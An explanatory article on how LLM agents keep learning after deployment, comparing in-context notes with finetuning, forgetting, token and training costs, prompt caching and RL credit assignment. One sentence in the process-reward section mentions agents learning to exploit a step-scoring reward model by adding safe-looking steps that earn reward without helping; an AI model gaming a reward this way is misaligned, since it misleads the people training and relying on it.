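# How LLM agents keep learning after deployment: adapting in context or finetuning

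## Learning in the weights and learning in the context

Continual learning is a system's ability to improve over time from its own experience without losing useful abilities. An agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that acts in an environment over many turns. The model writes a command, a database query or a message, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text for the model's next turn. *REM* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, notes that agents now run unattended for hours and through hundreds of steps. But the experience they gather rarely makes them better at later work.

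For example, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 questions in sequence about a database of Amazon product reviews whose layout they had never seen. The designers deliberately made the layout awkward. The column `vrf` marks a verified purchase, the electronics reviews are in the table `g2_reviews`, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering. A correct answer after *q* queries earns 1 − *q*/15 points, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

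One of the questions asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. An agent with notes on the table and column needs a single query, while an agent without them needs two or three, and needs them again the next time someone asks about electronics. These extra queries add up over the whole run. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 13.9 of a possible 40 points when the earlier questions and answers stayed in its context, and about 5.5 when it answered each question without access to the others. *AgentSM* (2026), a paper on agents that turn questions into database queries, describes the same pattern on other databases, where an agent without stored experience kept issuing exploratory queries and spent most of its steps working out the layout.

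### Weights, context and reward

What the model does next depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set in training and stay the same while the model works. The context is the text that the model reads before it produces its next output: the instructions, the question, and the queries so far with their results. Its maximum length is the context window. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the model's behaviour as a policy π_θ(· | *c*), the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to its possible outputs when it reads the context *c*. For a fixed model architecture, experience can therefore influence later behaviour through θ or through *c*.

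An attempt is one run of the agent at one task, from first action to final outcome. A trajectory is the record of an attempt's observations, actions and outcome. Many environments also return a reward, a numerical score for the result. In the database test, the reward for a correct answer is the share of the query budget that the agent saved. Learning in the weights and learning in the context both aim to raise the average total reward over future attempts.

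Finetuning changes the weights θ by training an already trained model further, using examples or reward. To finetune by examples, developers collect good outputs, such as trajectories that ended in correct answers, and adjust the weights to make those outputs more likely. Finetuning by reward is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't require example answers. The agent makes attempts, a grader scores them, and the update makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

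GRPO, a common method for finetuning by reward, compares the reward for each attempt at a question with the average reward for a group of attempts at that question. Suppose an agent tries one question 16 times and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The group average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. In the plain version, every action in an attempt receives that same number, so a pointless query in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the query that found the answer. Working out which actions caused an outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

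Developers often leave the main weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix inside the model, and training changes only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has 262,144 trainable numbers, less than 2% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. This still counts as a change to θ, but removing the adapter restores the original model.

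In-context adaptation changes *c* and leaves θ fixed. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of a large language model to pick up a task from a few demonstrations in its context with no further training, which researchers showed in 2020. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, dates the agent version to 2023, when methods appeared that saved lessons and reusable skills from one attempt for use in the next. The database agent, for example, could save a one-line lesson that verified purchases of electronics are the rows of `g2_reviews` where `vrf` is 1.

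### One notation for both routes

*Continual Learning Exam* puts the two routes into one formula. Let θ stand for the weights, *s* for the state that the agent keeps outside them (notes, skills, saved trajectories), and *e* for new experience, including any reward or feedback. Learning is then an update *U*:

(θ, *s*) → *U*(θ, *s*, *e*) = (θ′, *s*′)

Finetuning on past attempts changes the weights from θ to θ′ and can leave the notes *s* unchanged. In-context adaptation keeps θ and changes the notes to *s*′. An agent can also change both after the same experience.

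The stored state *s*, such as notes on a disk, can grow almost without limit, but only the part that the software copies into the context *c* affects the next action. An agent may have a correct note about the `vrf` column and still use three queries to rediscover the same information because the software did not fetch the note.

An agent can use a note from the next question onwards, but the note takes up room in the context and adds computation whenever the model reads it, as Mirtaheri and colleagues point out. A lesson stored in the weights takes up no room in the context, but the update itself requires a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others. Mistakes are also easier to undo in a note, which a person can open, correct or delete. Once training has spread an experience across the weights, it is much harder to locate, trace to its source or remove, according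 to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026).

### How each route forgets

The formula does not guarantee that the new pair (θ′, *s*′) does as well on earlier tasks as the old pair did. A neural network stores what it has learned in shared weights, so an update for a new task also changes weights that an old task depends on. Research in 1989 showed that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first. A large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting.

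Some forgetting can be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then only on new biographies whose answers resembled those of one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined for good. The researchers attribute the collapse and recovery to a component shared by the internal representations of all the facts. Training on the new facts moves the representations along this component, so the old facts shift together, and they shift faster when the component is stronger. The shift disrupts recall of the old facts but barely changes their positions relative to one another, and it shrinks once the model has learned the new facts. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the permanent loss.

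When the new answers resembled both old sets, the collapse did not happen, and performance on both declined steadily. Most of this evidence concerns recall of facts, and an agent's skills may behave differently. Even so, a bad score straight after an update is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

An agent must be stable enough to keep old abilities and plastic enough to gain new ones, and a change that serves one aim often damages the other. In the database test, for example, the designers migrate the database after question 20, adding a new price column with updated prices to Electronics and leaving the old column in place. An agent that keeps using its note about the old column will run a valid query but report an outdated price, so it should forget that note.

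Tasks can interfere with each other even when memory is kept outside the weights and nothing needs to overwrite the older entries. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, with a model whose weights never changed. The agent did 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y", then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y", saving its trajectories as it went. It succeeded on 71.0% of new cleaning tasks, compared with 80.5% for an agent with memories of only the cleaning tasks. The trajectories from the simpler tasks looked relevant but lacked the cleaning step.

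The researchers also reversed the order. When the agent learned 200 of the simpler tasks after the cleaning tasks, its performance on cleaning fell by 5.5 percentage points, so it forgot without any change to its weights. Old and new entries compete for limited space in the context, and the right one gets harder to find as the store grows. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for an entry that is still in the store but ranks too low for the agent to retrieve it. According to the survey, external memory changes the conflict between stability and plasticity but does not resolve it.

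Learning stored as text can also be lost when the text is rewritten. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) took one small model through tool use, financial questions and biology, in that order. GEPA, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that improvement during the biology stage. A method that trained the weights, but kept the model's outputs close to those it gave before each new stage, finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. The risk of forgetting alone is therefore not a reason to prefer either finetuning or adapting in context.

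### The claim that finetuning is impractical

The best-known objection to learning in the weights is that finetuning is expensive and the training signal is noisy. *Skill Set Optimization* (Nottingham, Majumder et al., 2024) calls continual finetuning of language models "very expensive and often impractical", especially for sequences of decisions with long contexts and noisy credit assignment. It adds that training by reward is impossible with closed models, whose owners do not release the weights. Its own method keeps the weights fixed and places a set of skills in the context. The paper makes its claim about finetuning in a review of earlier work and gives no figures, so the claim is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

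For the hypothesis to hold, the agent must meet too few similar tasks for training to pay for itself, because training costs a large sum per update while a note costs a little each time the agent reads it. Long contexts must also hurt training more than they hurt in-context adaptation, which is not obvious, since Nottingham and colleagues themselves found that whole trajectories made poor examples, partly because they filled the context with about five times as much text as skills did.

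Noisy credit assignment counts against finetuning only if keeping notes in context is less affected by it. A single reward at the end of a long attempt is a crude signal, but it can still be useful if the noise averages out over a practical number of attempts. Learning in context has the same difficulty in another form, because the agent, or whoever runs it, still has to decide which lesson to take from a failed attempt.

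Closed weights prevent everyone except the model's owner from training it, no matter how cheap training becomes. Models with public weights don't have this restriction.

Developers have since trained agents by reinforcement learning on long tasks. Cursor's *Composer*, a model for programming agents, learned by working on real software problems in large codebases with search and editing tools. In March 2026 Cursor said that it also trains on the deployed model's interactions with real users and produces a new version every five hours. This is continual finetuning on the kind of task the 2024 claim was about.

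Smaller-scale evidence supports the same conclusion. Mirtaheri and colleagues used GRPO to train a LoRA adapter on a nine-billion-parameter model, using only the agent's own attempts, some of them 40 turns long, at between 21 and 44 tasks in each of four environments. With no notes in the context, average success on tasks the agent had not yet tried rose from 28.8% to 37.0%, so the reward signal was good enough to learn from. Keeping past attempts in the context, with the weights fixed, reached 49.4%.

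The difficulties that Nottingham and colleagues named remain. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes how mistaken and redundant tool calls in realistic trajectories made finetuning a coding model on examples unstable, so noise is a problem even without rewards. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* describes finetuning all the weights as often too costly for frequent updates. Cursor can train every five hours because all of its product's users supply attempts and it has built the infrastructure to collect them. The owner of an agent that answers questions about one database has far fewer attempts to learn from, and fewer later questions over which to recover the cost.

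## Estimating what each route costs

The owner of a database agent can roughly estimate the cost of both routes before choosing one. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and publish their rates. The owner has to supply the number of turns in a typical attempt and the amount of text each turn adds.

Take a hypothetical agent that needs 30 turns per task. Its first prompt (instructions, tool descriptions and the question) has 4,000 tokens. Each turn adds 1,000 more, of which the model writes 300 and the tools return 700, so the finished record has 34,000 tokens. The model reads far more than that, because it keeps nothing between turns and the software has to send the whole context again each time. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models with public weights, gives a formula for the total. With *T* turns, a first prompt of *P* tokens and *D* tokens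 added per turn, one attempt reads

*T* × *P* + *D* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens.

For the hypothetical agent this comes to 120,000 + 435,000 = 555,000 tokens. At 60 turns it would be about 2 million, because the second term grows with the square of the number of turns.

### What a round of finetuning by reward requires

A small training run might have three rounds, each starting with 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks, for a total of 4,800 attempts. Each attempt needs its own copy of the environment so that its changes don't affect the others. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists containers (isolated computing environments) at $0.03 for a 20-minute session with 1 GB of memory and $0.12 with 4 GB. At one session per attempt, the containers would cost between $144 and $576. Building a safe copy of a customer's live system also takes engineers' time, which these prices don't include.

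Next, something has to grade the attempts. A program that compares a database answer with the right one costs almost nothing to run, but a language model grader adds token costs. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour for training its o4-mini model. That price covers time spent on attempts, grading, weight updates and validation, but not a model grader's tokens. A slow grader also raises the bill by lengthening the run, and a reasoning model can take ten times as long to grade as a non-reasoning one.

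The developer must also store the trajectories, including the probability of each action when the agent took it, because GRPO compares that probability with the action's probability under the current weights. Disk space for this costs little, since 4,800 attempts of 34,000 tokens come to 163 million tokens, or less than a gigabyte of plain text.

The gradient step needs much more of the expensive memory on graphics processors (GPUs). Backpropagation works backwards from the outcome to find how each weight should change, and while it runs, the GPUs must hold intermediate results from the forward pass. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate rates for reading, generating and training. For GLM-5.3, a large model with public weights, a million tokens cost $3.78 to read for the first time, $0.756 to re-read, $12.15 to generate and $14.58 to train on. At these rates, one attempt by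 the hypothetical agent costs $0.52 for reading, $0.11 for writing and $0.50 for the gradient step, or $1.12 altogether. The same attempt costs about $0.10 with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and $2.14 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

After each round, the developer should test whether the agent has lost earlier abilities. Running 500 old tasks once after each of three rounds adds 1,500 attempts. These attempts involve no gradient step, and with GLM-5.3 they cost about $940 on top of a training bill of about $5,400.

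The last cost is serving the finetuned model. According to Fireworks AI's *Cost structure*, a finetuned adapter needs a dedicated deployment, meaning GPUs that the adapter's owner rents by the second. Fireworks AI charges $8.00 per hour for an Nvidia H100, a GPU with 80 GB of memory, or $192 per day. Up to 100 adapters can share a deployment of the same base model, so an owner with 100 customers and one adapter for each would pay $1.92 per adapter per day on one H100. The company's price page also mentions shared capacity for finetuned models, which would remove the rental charge.

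### When the provider keeps the weights

Customers can train a closed model only if its owner sells training as a service. Amazon does this for its own Nova Lite 2.0, one of four models listed in AWS's *Multi-turn reinforcement learning*.

OpenAI is phasing out finetuning, on a timetable given in its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting finetuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's finetuning price list now has only two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and it has deprecated both.

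A finetuned model also becomes unavailable when its base model is retired. OpenAI scheduled the finetuned o4-mini for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so customers who had paid $100 per hour to train it had to start again elsewhere. An adapter only fits the base model it was trained on, whereas an agent's owner can put the same notes into a new model's context the day that model comes out, though they may not help it as much.

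### Training without backpropagation

GPU memory limits who can run the gradient step. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed by using evolution strategies, which change the weights at random and keep the changes that help.

The method adds a small random change σ**ε**ᵢ to all the weights θ at once, where σ sets the size of the change. It runs the altered agent, records the total reward *R*ᵢ, and subtracts the change again. It only has to store the random seed, the number from which the computer can regenerate **ε**ᵢ. After *G* such trials, it converts each reward to a standardized score *R̂*ᵢ (its distance from the average, in standard deviations) and updates the weights:

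θ ← θ + (α/*G*) Σ *R̂*ᵢ **ε**ᵢ

Here α is the step size. With two trials, one that succeeds and one that fails, the scores are +1 and −1, so the weights move towards the first random change and away from the second. The method uses only the overall result of each attempt and doesn't backpropagate through its actions, so it needs no more GPU memory than running the model. The researchers also shrink σ during training, so the search becomes finer.

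They compared the method with GRPO and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going at each turn. The agent, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, solved Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. It filled at most one cell per turn and received a reward only at the end.

| Method | GPU memory | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
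|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.41 GB | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 89.40 GB | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| GRPO (better of two settings) | 58.88 GB | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Agentic ESOpt | 8.41 GB | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

Agentic ESOpt needed a seventh of GRPO's memory, but it had the best success rate only on the longest puzzles. Zheng and colleagues expected it to do better there because GRPO's update adds up one noisy term per action, so under their assumptions its noise grows with the number of turns. Their method makes one random change per attempt, however long the attempt lasts. The evidence for this is thin because each test set had only 32 puzzles. Agentic ESOpt's lead on the longest ones, 53.1% to 40.6%, is a difference of four puzzles.

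With this method, training on the longest puzzles took 9.4 hours on four H100s, compared with 19.0 hours for GRPO. At Fireworks AI's rate, that is about $300 instead of $610. However, the method ran 32 trials per update, while GRPO ran eight attempts. The extra trials use only GPU time in Sudoku, but they matter more when each one occupies a browser session or a copy of a company's database. Fewer trials didn't work well with this model. In a simpler version of the method, success on the longest puzzles was 22.9% with 16 trials per update and 3.0% with eight.

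The memory saving matters most for large models. Zheng and colleagues also trained all the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model on the same four H100s, which they considered impractical with reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 browser tasks, rose from 29.5% to 36.2%. The untrained model reached 33.9% when its context included a skill written from its own attempts, so the skill alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training.

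### What in-context adaptation requires

Writing, storing and fetching lessons also costs money. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds the upkeep of validating, organizing, updating and deleting what the agent writes. The survey coded 435 works and found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing or removing it, so published cost figures may well leave out part of the upkeep.

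Writing a lesson takes one more call to the model, in which it reads the attempt and summarizes what to remember. At the current rates for Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, reading a 34,000-token attempt without caching and writing a 500-token lesson costs about $0.15. If the agent writes the lesson as soon as it finishes, while the provider still has the conversation in its cache, the same call costs less than $0.02. Testing lessons before keeping them adds the cost of more attempts, though GEPA generally needs far fewer attempts than GRPO.

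Storing notes is nearly free, but searching them can add a noticeable cost. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for searchable files, with the first gigabyte free, and 20,000 tokens of notes take up roughly 80 kilobytes. OpenAI also charges $2.50 per thousand searches, so an agent that searches its notes at each of 30 turns spends $0.075 per task on searches, which can be as much as it spends on reading the results.

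The notes are usually the largest cost, because the model re-reads them at every turn. A 20,000-token memory kept in the context for 30 turns adds 600,000 tokens to each task, more than the 555,000 that the hypothetical agent already reads.

### Prompt caching

Most of that reading is repetition. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins with the same text. The match must be exact from the first token, and the provider must reprocess everything after any change. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

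The table shows current prices per million tokens for a few models and the cost of re-reading a 20,000-token memory over 30 turns. The last column applies when the memory is already in the cache at the start of the task.

| Model | Ordinary input | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache | Memory per task, no cache | Memory per task, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $4.80 | $0.12 |
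| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $2.40 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | $4.80 | $0.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $1.20 | $0.06 |
| GLM 5.3 on Fireworks AI | $1.40 | no extra fee | $0.26 | $0.84 | $0.16 |

At the write prices in the table, the cache expires after five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Both companies offer a longer lifetime at a higher price. An agent that handles one task a day therefore pays to write its notes into the cache for every task.

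Editing the notes also loses the discount. Suppose the notes are at the start of the context and the model is Claude Opus 5.5. If the notes stay the same for the whole task, writing them into the cache costs $0.10 and reading them back over the other 29 turns costs about $0.12. If the agent rewrites them before every turn, it pays the write price each time, for a total of $3.00 per task. The conversation after the notes loses its discount too, because the text before it has changed.

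Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, avoids this by delaying when memory edits take effect. According to Anthropic, it reads the main memory file, `CLAUDE.md`, when a session starts and keeps that version in the context until the user clears or compacts the conversation or restarts the program. An agent that writes a new lesson itself loses little by waiting, since the lesson is already in its conversation. Claude Code adds skills at the end of the conversation when it needs them, so everything before them stays in the cache.

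Keeping the full history in context can therefore be cheaper than shortening it. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), agents did tasks built as a chain of 60 links. Adding each new turn to the end of a full history cost $2.03 per run without caching and $0.37 with it. A shorter context, which a separate component rewrote at intervals, cost $0.74 without caching and still $0.66 with it, mostly because each rewrite put new text in the cache. Rewriting every 20 steps instead of every five lowered the cost to $0.55.

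The agent with the full history was cheaper but succeeded on only 74% of runs, while the agent with the rewritten context succeeded on all of them, although the samples were small. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.51 per successful run for the full history and $0.55 for the rewritten context at its cheapest, so accounting for failures removes most of the price advantage.

Bugs can also stop an agent from getting the discount. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them produced no error. The agent still gave correct answers, but its owner paid more. One program rebuilt its opening instructions every turn, which raised its costs by about 75%. Others put the current time near the start of the prompt, so no two prompts matched. In 23 cases, caching worked but the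 program added up or displayed the token counts wrongly. To confirm that the discount applies, an owner should check the provider's bill as well as the agent's own usage figures.

### Working out the break-even point

If training costs *K* dollars and re-reading notes costs *m* dollars per task, the two routes break even after *K*/*m* tasks, and training costs less beyond that. This assumes that the trained agent needs no notes, succeeds as often as one that uses notes, and otherwise costs the same to run.

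At an illustrative price of $0.30 per million tokens, re-reading 600,000 tokens of notes costs $0.18 per task. If each attempt costs $0.20, the 4,800 attempts in the training run cost $960. If finetuning removes the need to re-read the notes, it recovers that $960 after about 5,300 tasks. The gradient step, the tests and serving cost extra.

At published prices, the break-even point is much further away. The next table uses Thinking Machines' rates for training the hypothetical agent, including the gradient step, and Fireworks AI's rates for running the same model with notes.

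| Model | One training attempt | 4,800 attempts | Notes per task | Break-even | Break-even with no cache discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | $1.12 | $5,400 | $0.156 | 34,600 tasks | 6,400 tasks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.14 | $10,260 | $0.12 | 85,500 tasks | 8,500 tasks |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.28 | $1,360 | $0.0036 | 379,000 tasks | 7,600 tasks |

The example calculation combined a small model's training price with a large model's cached-input price. In practice, a model that is cheap to train is usually also cheap to run with notes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the lowest training bill in the table but the most distant break-even point, because its cached input costs only $0.006 per million tokens.

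The caching discount affects these estimates more than any other single assumption. Without it, finetuning breaks even at 6,000 to 9,000 tasks for all three models. So before prompt caching, the cost argument against finetuning was much weaker than it is now, at least for an agent with a large memory and a steady stream of work.

Serving the adapter can delay break-even further. GLM 5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, it needs at least ten H100s, which cost $1,920 per day at Fireworks AI's rate. Running the untrained model on shared capacity, with notes, costs about $0.38 per task. An owner who has to rent GPUs for the adapter would therefore need to run about 5,100 tasks a day to match that, before counting the cost of training. Serving is much less of a problem for smaller models that fit on one GPU, or when a provider serves adapters on shared capacity.

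Each adapter also has its own break-even point, so an owner with 50 customers, each with its own database layout, has to reach it for every customer.

Training loses money if the environment changes before the savings on notes cover its cost. Suppose the database gets a new layout every 2,000 tasks. At the illustrative prices, notes for those tasks cost $360 and training costs $960, so an owner who retrains for each layout loses $600 each time. Continuing from the previous adapter may be cheaper than starting over. If one round of 1,600 attempts is enough, it costs $320, which the owner recovers after about 1,800 tasks, just before the layout changes again. With GLM 5.3 at published prices, even one round costs $1,800, while notes for 2,000 tasks cost $312.

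An agent with good notes may need fewer turns, which lowers the cost of everything else it reads and writes. With GLM 5.3, a 30-turn task costs about $0.22 without notes. If 20,000 tokens of notes cut the task to 24 turns, it costs $0.28 including the notes. A trained agent that still takes 30 turns then saves only $0.06 per task over the agent with notes, and the break-even point rises from 34,600 tasks to about 86,000. If the notes cut the task to 19 turns, it costs $0.21, and training never pays for itself.

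Training can shorten attempts too. If both agents finish in 20 turns, the trained one saves the full $0.104 price of reading the notes and breaks even after about 52,000 tasks. An owner should therefore measure how many turns each route takes before relying on token prices.

The size of the memory is easier to control. If the software fetches only the 2,000 tokens relevant to the task, the notes cost a tenth as much, and saving two turns out of 30 is enough to cover that cost.

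## Assigning credit when the weights are trained

The training costs in the previous section are based on the assumption that 4,800 attempts are enough to improve the agent. That depends on how much the agent can learn from each attempt. A single pass or fail after 30 turns gives little information about which of the 30 decisions to repeat. In 2024, Nottingham and colleagues cited this noisy credit assignment as a drawback of finetuning.

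### What the reward does to each action

GRPO, PPO and most other reinforcement learning methods for language models estimate a policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights θ so that the average reward rises. For one attempt of *H* steps, where a step is the agent's action in one turn, the estimate is

*ĝ* = (*R* − *b*) × Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, *c*ₜ is the context the model read before it, *R* is the final reward and *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward. The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) is the direction in which changing the weights most increases the log-probability of that action. Training averages *ĝ* over many attempts and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the average. The multiplier (*R* − *b*) doesn't depend on *t*, so it scales the gradient for every action in the attempt by the same amount.

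In GRPO the baseline is the group's average reward. In the earlier group of 16 attempts with four successes, every step of a success therefore gets a multiplier of +0.75 and every step of a failure gets −0.25. The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every multiplier is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. For a task that the agent completes 5% of the time, that happens in 44% of groups.

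Suppose success depends on one query that finds the right table, and this query occurs in all four successes and in no failure. Its total push is 4 × 0.75 = +3. The agent also sometimes runs a pointless query that lists the database's users. By chance, this query occurs in two successes and two failures, so its total push is 1.5 − 0.5 = +1. If it had occurred at the same rate in successes and failures, in one success and three failures, the pushes would have cancelled. They do cancel over enough groups, so the practical question is how many attempts that takes.

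### Why longer attempts need more data

Suppose one step decides the outcome and the others have no effect on it. Only the decisive step contributes to the average of *ĝ*, and the size of its contribution, *m*, doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant steps.

Each irrelevant step adds a push that averages zero over many attempts but is not zero in any one of them. Let its variance be at most *C*. Pushes at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to at most *CH*. Averaging over *B* attempts divides this by *B*, and the squared signal relative to the noise is at least

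*m*² × *B* / (*C* × *H*)

To keep this ratio constant as attempts get longer, *B* has to grow in proportion to *H*. An agent whose attempts last 100 steps would need about five times as many attempts as one whose attempts last 20 steps.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for rewards between 0 and 1 and measures the noise in two simulated control tasks. When attempts grew from 5 steps to 200, a factor of 40, the variance relative to the squared signal rose 41-fold for a swinging pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for a running robot (from 144 to 4,032). These results fit the proportional rule well, but they come from small networks that output motor commands, and nobody has made the same measurement on a large language model agent.

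The rule depends on assumptions that don't hold for many tasks, such as a bounded total reward. Wei and colleagues note that if every step gives its own reward and the total grows with length, standard bounds on the variance grow with the cube of the number of steps.

The assumption that the signal *m* does not shrink is more damaging, because *m* does shrink when every step has to go right. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models for longer chains of reasoning, derives that in such tasks the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of attempts times the overall success rate, once that rate is low. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the agent completes 20 steps in 1.2% of attempts and 40 steps in 0.013%. Doubling the length then requires more than 80 times as many attempts to keep the same ratio, while the proportional rule predicts twice as many.

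*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the variance of the outcome itself can grow exponentially with trajectory length. That cannot be true of a pass-or-fail reward, whose variance never exceeds 0.25. With such rewards, the exponential damage comes from successes becoming rarer as trajectories get longer. The paper also notes that rare actions add a disproportionate amount of noise because their log-probabilities change steeply with the weights.

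Some tasks are easier than the proportional rule predicts. If many steps matter, each adds to the signal, and in Wei and colleagues' control tasks the squared signal grew with length. So the rule is a fair guide for tasks with a few decisive steps and a success rate that holds steady as attempts get longer. It is much too optimistic for long chains in which any error causes failure.

### Rewards for progress

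The most direct remedy is to reward progress before the task ends. Some environments already provide the evidence needed. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the reply "Nothing happens" usually follows a useless action. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing et al., 2026) gives each action −1 for such a reply, +1 for replies like "You pick up…", and 0 otherwise, with a further penalty when several actions in a row achieve nothing. These scores scale the credit that each step would otherwise receive. The method needs no extra model, but somebody has to write the lists of good and bad replies for each environment. Opening a drawer also earns +1 even if the drawer is irrelevant to the task.

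A process reward model is trained to score each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes one way to get the training labels, which is to run several continuations from each step and mark the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. The agent can learn to exploit such a model by adding safe-looking steps that collect reward without helping. One surveyed method therefore values a step by the worst score that comes after it instead of by the sum, so that good-looking steps can't make up for an error.

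In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) predict a coding agent's final reward from the first part of its attempt. A language model judges that part against criteria drawn from related past tasks. Cutting attempts short reduces noise in training. Agents trained with these predictions scored 1.9 percentage points higher than agents trained on complete attempts, and their training used 52.7% fewer tokens.

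Cursor says credit assignment gets harder when attempts span hundreds of thousands of tokens. To train Composer 2.5, released in 2026, Cursor kept ordinary rewards and added written feedback on particular mistakes, such as an incorrect tool call.

### Learned critics

The second model that PPO trains is called a critic. From the context at each step, it estimates how much reward the attempt will end up earning. Where the only reward comes at the end, the credit for an earlier step is the change in that estimate:

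δₜ = *V*(*c*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*c*ₜ)

Suppose the critic estimates the database agent's chance of success at 25% at the start, 60% after it finds the right table, and still 60% after the pointless query. Finding the table then gets a credit of +0.35, and the pointless query gets 0. Because the critic can be wrong, PPO blends these changes with the actual outcome.

More attempts average out noise but do not remove a critic's systematic errors, so a critic should help most when attempts are scarce. Wei and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on tasks in a computer terminal. Attempts averaged 26 to 30 turns, with a limit of 64, and hidden tests graded the result. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, PPO, which uses a critic, beat GRPO, which does not, by up to 5.9 percentage points. With 2,048, the two were within 0.6 points.

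PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At Fireworks AI's price of $8 per hour for an H100, that is about $730 instead of $2,740. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO was 18% to 29% cheaper. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

The critic needs initial training of its own, because an untrained critic can do harm. Wei and colleagues pretrained theirs for 250 updates of 64 attempts each and let it see the grading tests, which the agent could not. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that starting with an untrained critic was a major bottleneck. To keep the critic reliable, they updated it twice for every update of the agent and froze part of its weights. A follow-up, *Li²SAO* (2026), treats the errors from an untrained critic as its central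 problem.

Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, uses only one attempt per task, whereas GRPO needs a group. This matters after deployment because a real user's request normally happens once, and repeating it 16 times requires 16 copies of the environment. They simulated that setting with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice. The critic adjusted to each change faster than a running average of recent rewards did, since the average still included rewards from the old style.

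### Comparing attempts from the same state

Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state. If six attempts reach the kitchen counter with a dirty mug, and the three that go to the sink succeed while the three that go to the fridge fail, the choice at the counter deserves the credit. GiGPO, a 2025 method, finds steps with identical observations within a group of attempts. It scores each step by the reward its attempt earned afterwards, minus the average for all steps that share the observation, and adds this score to GRPO's ordinary credit.

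The method needs states that recur, as they do in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes matching states as difficult for coding agents, because they often take more than 100 turns and each attempt leaves the repository in a different condition. Agents with different histories can also receive identical observations. For example, an agent that has already cleaned a mug may read the same description of the counter as one that has not.

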